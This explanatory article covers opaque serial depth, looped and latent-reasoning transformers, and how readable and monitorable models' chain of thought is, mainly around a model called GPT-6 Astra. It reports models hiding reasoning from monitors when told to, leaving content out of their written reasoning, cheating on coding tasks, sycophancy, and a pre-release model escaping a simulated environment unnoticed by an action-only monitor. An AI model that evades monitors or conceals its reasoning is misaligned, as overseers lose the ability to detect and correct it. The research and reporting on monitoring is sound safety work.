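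$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, whose depth would depend only on the size of the input and not on the length of the original calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network's design.

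Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of serial computation steps between two points that people can read. If written tokens count as readable, writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass through the model's layers.

Gemma 3 27B can take at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ successive steps before it writes something, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum of 131,072 tokens, this bound is 11,662. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4,490, so having 27 times as many parameters raises the bound by a factor of only about 2.6. This suggests that making ordinary transformers larger does little to reduce their need to write down long calculations.

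The number limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, not how much work it can do in parallel, and it doesn't measure how well the model uses them. One model might solve far harder problems without writing out its reasoning than another of the same depth.

### What looping and feedback change

The result depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user but suggest two tests. One is whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The other is whether training pushed the model to produce something like human writing there.

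In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a fixed rule for which points in a model's computation count as readable, which it later published in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A point counts only if the model first learned to imitate human-understandable material there, the outputs are tokens whose meanings come from that learning, and developers have not changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. The output of a natural language autoencoder would not count if training had strongly optimised it to encode activations, because its words could become a code.

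For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per token and a text of $n$ tokens, Redwood gives this approximation, in which the brackets round up:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\big)$$

A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160, since $\log_2 8{,}192 = 13$ and $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$.

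A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through the same layers several times before producing an output. A latent-reasoning model feeds its final activations back in as the next input without first converting them into a word. Both models make these repeated passes without producing text in between, so the depth of computation that can't be read as text is the total depth of all the passes.

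| Design, using the same 60 layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 5,160 |
| Looped twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Looped ten times for each token | 51,600 |
| Feeding activations back for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

The model that loops twice is no deeper than an ordinary model with 120 layers, so the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all. Redwood found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. In this example, four loops would exceed the depth of the deepest open model it found, and seven would exceed the range it expects for closed models.

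The calculation for looped models assumes that internal results cannot pass from a late stage at one token to an early stage at the next. But in some looped designs, the loops share a memory for storing results, so an early loop could read what a late loop computed for the previous token. The opaque path could then grow with the length of the text, even if each token passed through only a few loops.

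Other designs can also lengthen the path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if layers carry a running state from one token to the next, the bound grows linearly with the length of the text instead of logarithmically. If a model can store activations and read them in later conversations, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the path's length.

A low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning, because Redwood's rule counts text as readable even if later training has made it illegible in practice. A high depth can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long sequences of very small computations, which Redwood attributes to a flaw in its definition. However, Redwood finds Kimi K3's higher depth somewhat concerning.

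*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared a text diffusion model, which revises its draft over repeated steps, with the corresponding version of Gemma 4. The diffusion model's depth was 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 when the information passed between steps was treated as unreadable, but only 1.1 times when it was treated as readable.

### What researchers have decoded

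Experiments can test whether people can read the intermediate states of such models. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to earlier activations to see which words score highest.

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a GPT-2 model to replace some of its written reasoning steps with activations that it fed back to itself. One problem asked how far a man runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The first internal step decoded to "180" and "9", the intermediate results of two ways of doing the calculation (3 × 180 and 9 × 60). The researchers could recognise the numbers, but unlike a line of written working, the step contained parts of two solutions at once.

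In December 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues applied standard interpretability tools to another small model that reasons in activations. They found the intermediate results of short arithmetic problems at particular internal steps.

A related method, soft thinking, feeds a weighted mixture of possible words back into the model instead of a single chosen word. In principle, this lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that models mostly acted on the word with the most weight, so for those models, reading that word at each step would recover much of what influences the next step.

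Looped models have been harder to read. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, as it solved arithmetic problems. They tracked how highly the model ranked the intermediate and final results after each layer and loop, and found little evidence of a readable sequence of steps. What they could decode depended heavily on the layer and on whether they applied the final scoring step directly or ran the activations through the model's closing layers first.

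That inconsistency complicates the question of whether features are stable. If the same layer's activations need different decoding on different passes, one dictionary may not work for every pass, even though a looped model uses the same weights each time. Researchers could then have to check a feature across loops as well as across model versions.

Lu and colleagues also found that extra loops improved Huginn's arithmetic only slightly, and that it did much worse than models that write out their steps. Huginn may therefore have shown no readable sequence partly because it was doing little step-by-step reasoning. A more capable looped model could have internal steps that are clearer or harder to recognise.

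These successes all involve small models and problems whose intermediate answers the researchers already knew. Finding "180" in a calculation that should contain 180 is much easier than finding an unexpected plan. The results show that researchers can partly read reasoning in activations, but provide little evidence about whether this is possible in models that plan software projects or research.

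### How readable the written reasoning is

Reasoning that appears as text can still be hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, examined 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsense phrases and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

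The study also cut off the reasoning based on how legible it was, which reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggests the illegible parts helped the models reach their answers. It doesn't show that the strange words have a hidden meaning, because cutting text also reduces how much computation a model can do before it answers. The study considers several explanations, including habits left over from training that serve no purpose.

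OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported more encouraging results. It used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure how well another AI system, the monitor, could predict facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Some tests added a hint to the question and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the answer. Others checked whether the monitor could tell which solution method the model had used, or whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

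In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. In a test of sycophancy, however, the monitor rarely recognised the reasoning behind the behaviour.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A monitor can sometimes detect cheating in partly garbled text, and clear text can omit the reason for an answer. The studies also covered mostly different models, from companies that use different training methods.

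OpenAI's comparison of model sizes is the study most relevant to whether reasoning moves into activations. OpenAI trained models with pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation when answering. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

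This fits the idea that larger models can do more of their reasoning internally at each token. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and a medium-sized model departed noticeably from the trend. The capability evaluations covered mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off may differ for other tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra

The debate became more urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Shortly beforehand, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also made less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the technique as recurrent depth, which OpenAI used in part of the model.

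OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the original report as alarmist. According to Kahn, they said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than such changes in architecture.

In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI told Axios that this was not intentional and denied that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. Every language model does some reasoning in its activations, so OpenAI was probably denying only that Astra's design lets long reasoning bypass the text. That would still allow a small amount of looping.

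Kahn reports that several critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt looping and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. The number of loops matters because, as the worked example shows, two loops only double the depth, while ten multiply it by ten. OpenAI has not published the number of loops in Astra, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for it.

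*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, confirms part of the concern. When explicitly asked to evade monitoring in tests, Astra produced written reasoning that was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning needed for complex tasks, as the serial depth argument would predict if the model can do only a limited number of sequential steps without writing them down.

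These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, not how often it hides reasoning in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability under ordinary conditions separately and includes an outside evaluation by AISI.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues examined how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes, using both as rough proxies for monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning, and models with some architectural changes, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale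 them up.

This supports Pachocki's view that monitoring would get harder even without new architectures, but it also identifies some architectural changes as part of the cause. It is less reassuring than OpenAI's results from a year earlier, when reinforcement learning seemed to do little damage to monitorability. But the studies use different measures, so greater control over written reasoning in 2026 does not prove the earlier finding wrong.

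### What AISI measured in December

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the pre-release tests behind the institute's December warning. The most direct evidence is a mathematics test reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI gave models problems to solve without writing any working. Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

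The minutes measure how hard the problems are for people. Astra may not be doing the equivalent of 40 minutes of human thought, because it could remember a useful theorem or try many approaches in parallel. Even so, the rise from 6 to 40 minutes shows that a lack of written steps is now much weaker evidence that a model hasn't solved a difficult problem.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which Astra solves half of the tasks without a chain of thought. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

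The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, which left too few hard problems to show where it would start to fail. The tests that required short answers implied a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them, which reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered gave about 9 minutes.

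Results on single tasks don't depend on such assumptions. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1% for the earlier GPT-5.5. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, but only 31% on sudoku, compared with 25%. Astra can clearly do more without writing, but the gain varies by task, and a single time horizon doesn't show that variation.

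AISI also tested how well models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such an instruction.

Another experiment tested a monitor that was given only a model's actions. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. No earlier model had reached 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI had switched off the usual safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

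This last result shows why losing written reasoning would matter, since actions alone may not reveal what a model is trying to do. The monitor never had access to the written reasoning, so the result is not evidence that reasoning has moved into activations.

### What outside observers can infer

Outsiders can test a released model with written reasoning turned off. If the model solves a problem this way, it did the necessary computation in its activations. Repeating the tests on successive models can show that this ability is growing, as it has with Astra. The tests don't show how much of a model's reasoning happens in its activations when it can also reason in writing.

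They also cannot identify the cause of the growth. Astra might have a deeper architecture or use an ordinary depth more efficiently. Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, but that the cause is unclear. The evidence is also consistent with better pretraining, which Pachocki and colleagues found can improve reasoning without text. Outsiders would need details of the architecture to tell these explanations apart.

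Headlines have gone further than this evidence supports. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) connects the model to "neuralese", a dense internal language that people cannot read. Test scores show that Astra can reach answers without writing its steps. They do not show what form those steps take, which only someone with access to the activations could find out. Some steps may be as easy to decode as the intermediate results in small arithmetic models, and others may have no clear translation into words.

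More disclosure may come through regulation. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office. Those reports would not necessarily give independent researchers the activations they need to test an interpretability tool.

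If the agents involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face had written down less of their reasoning, the outside investigators would have had less evidence, and no internal evidence to replace what was missing.
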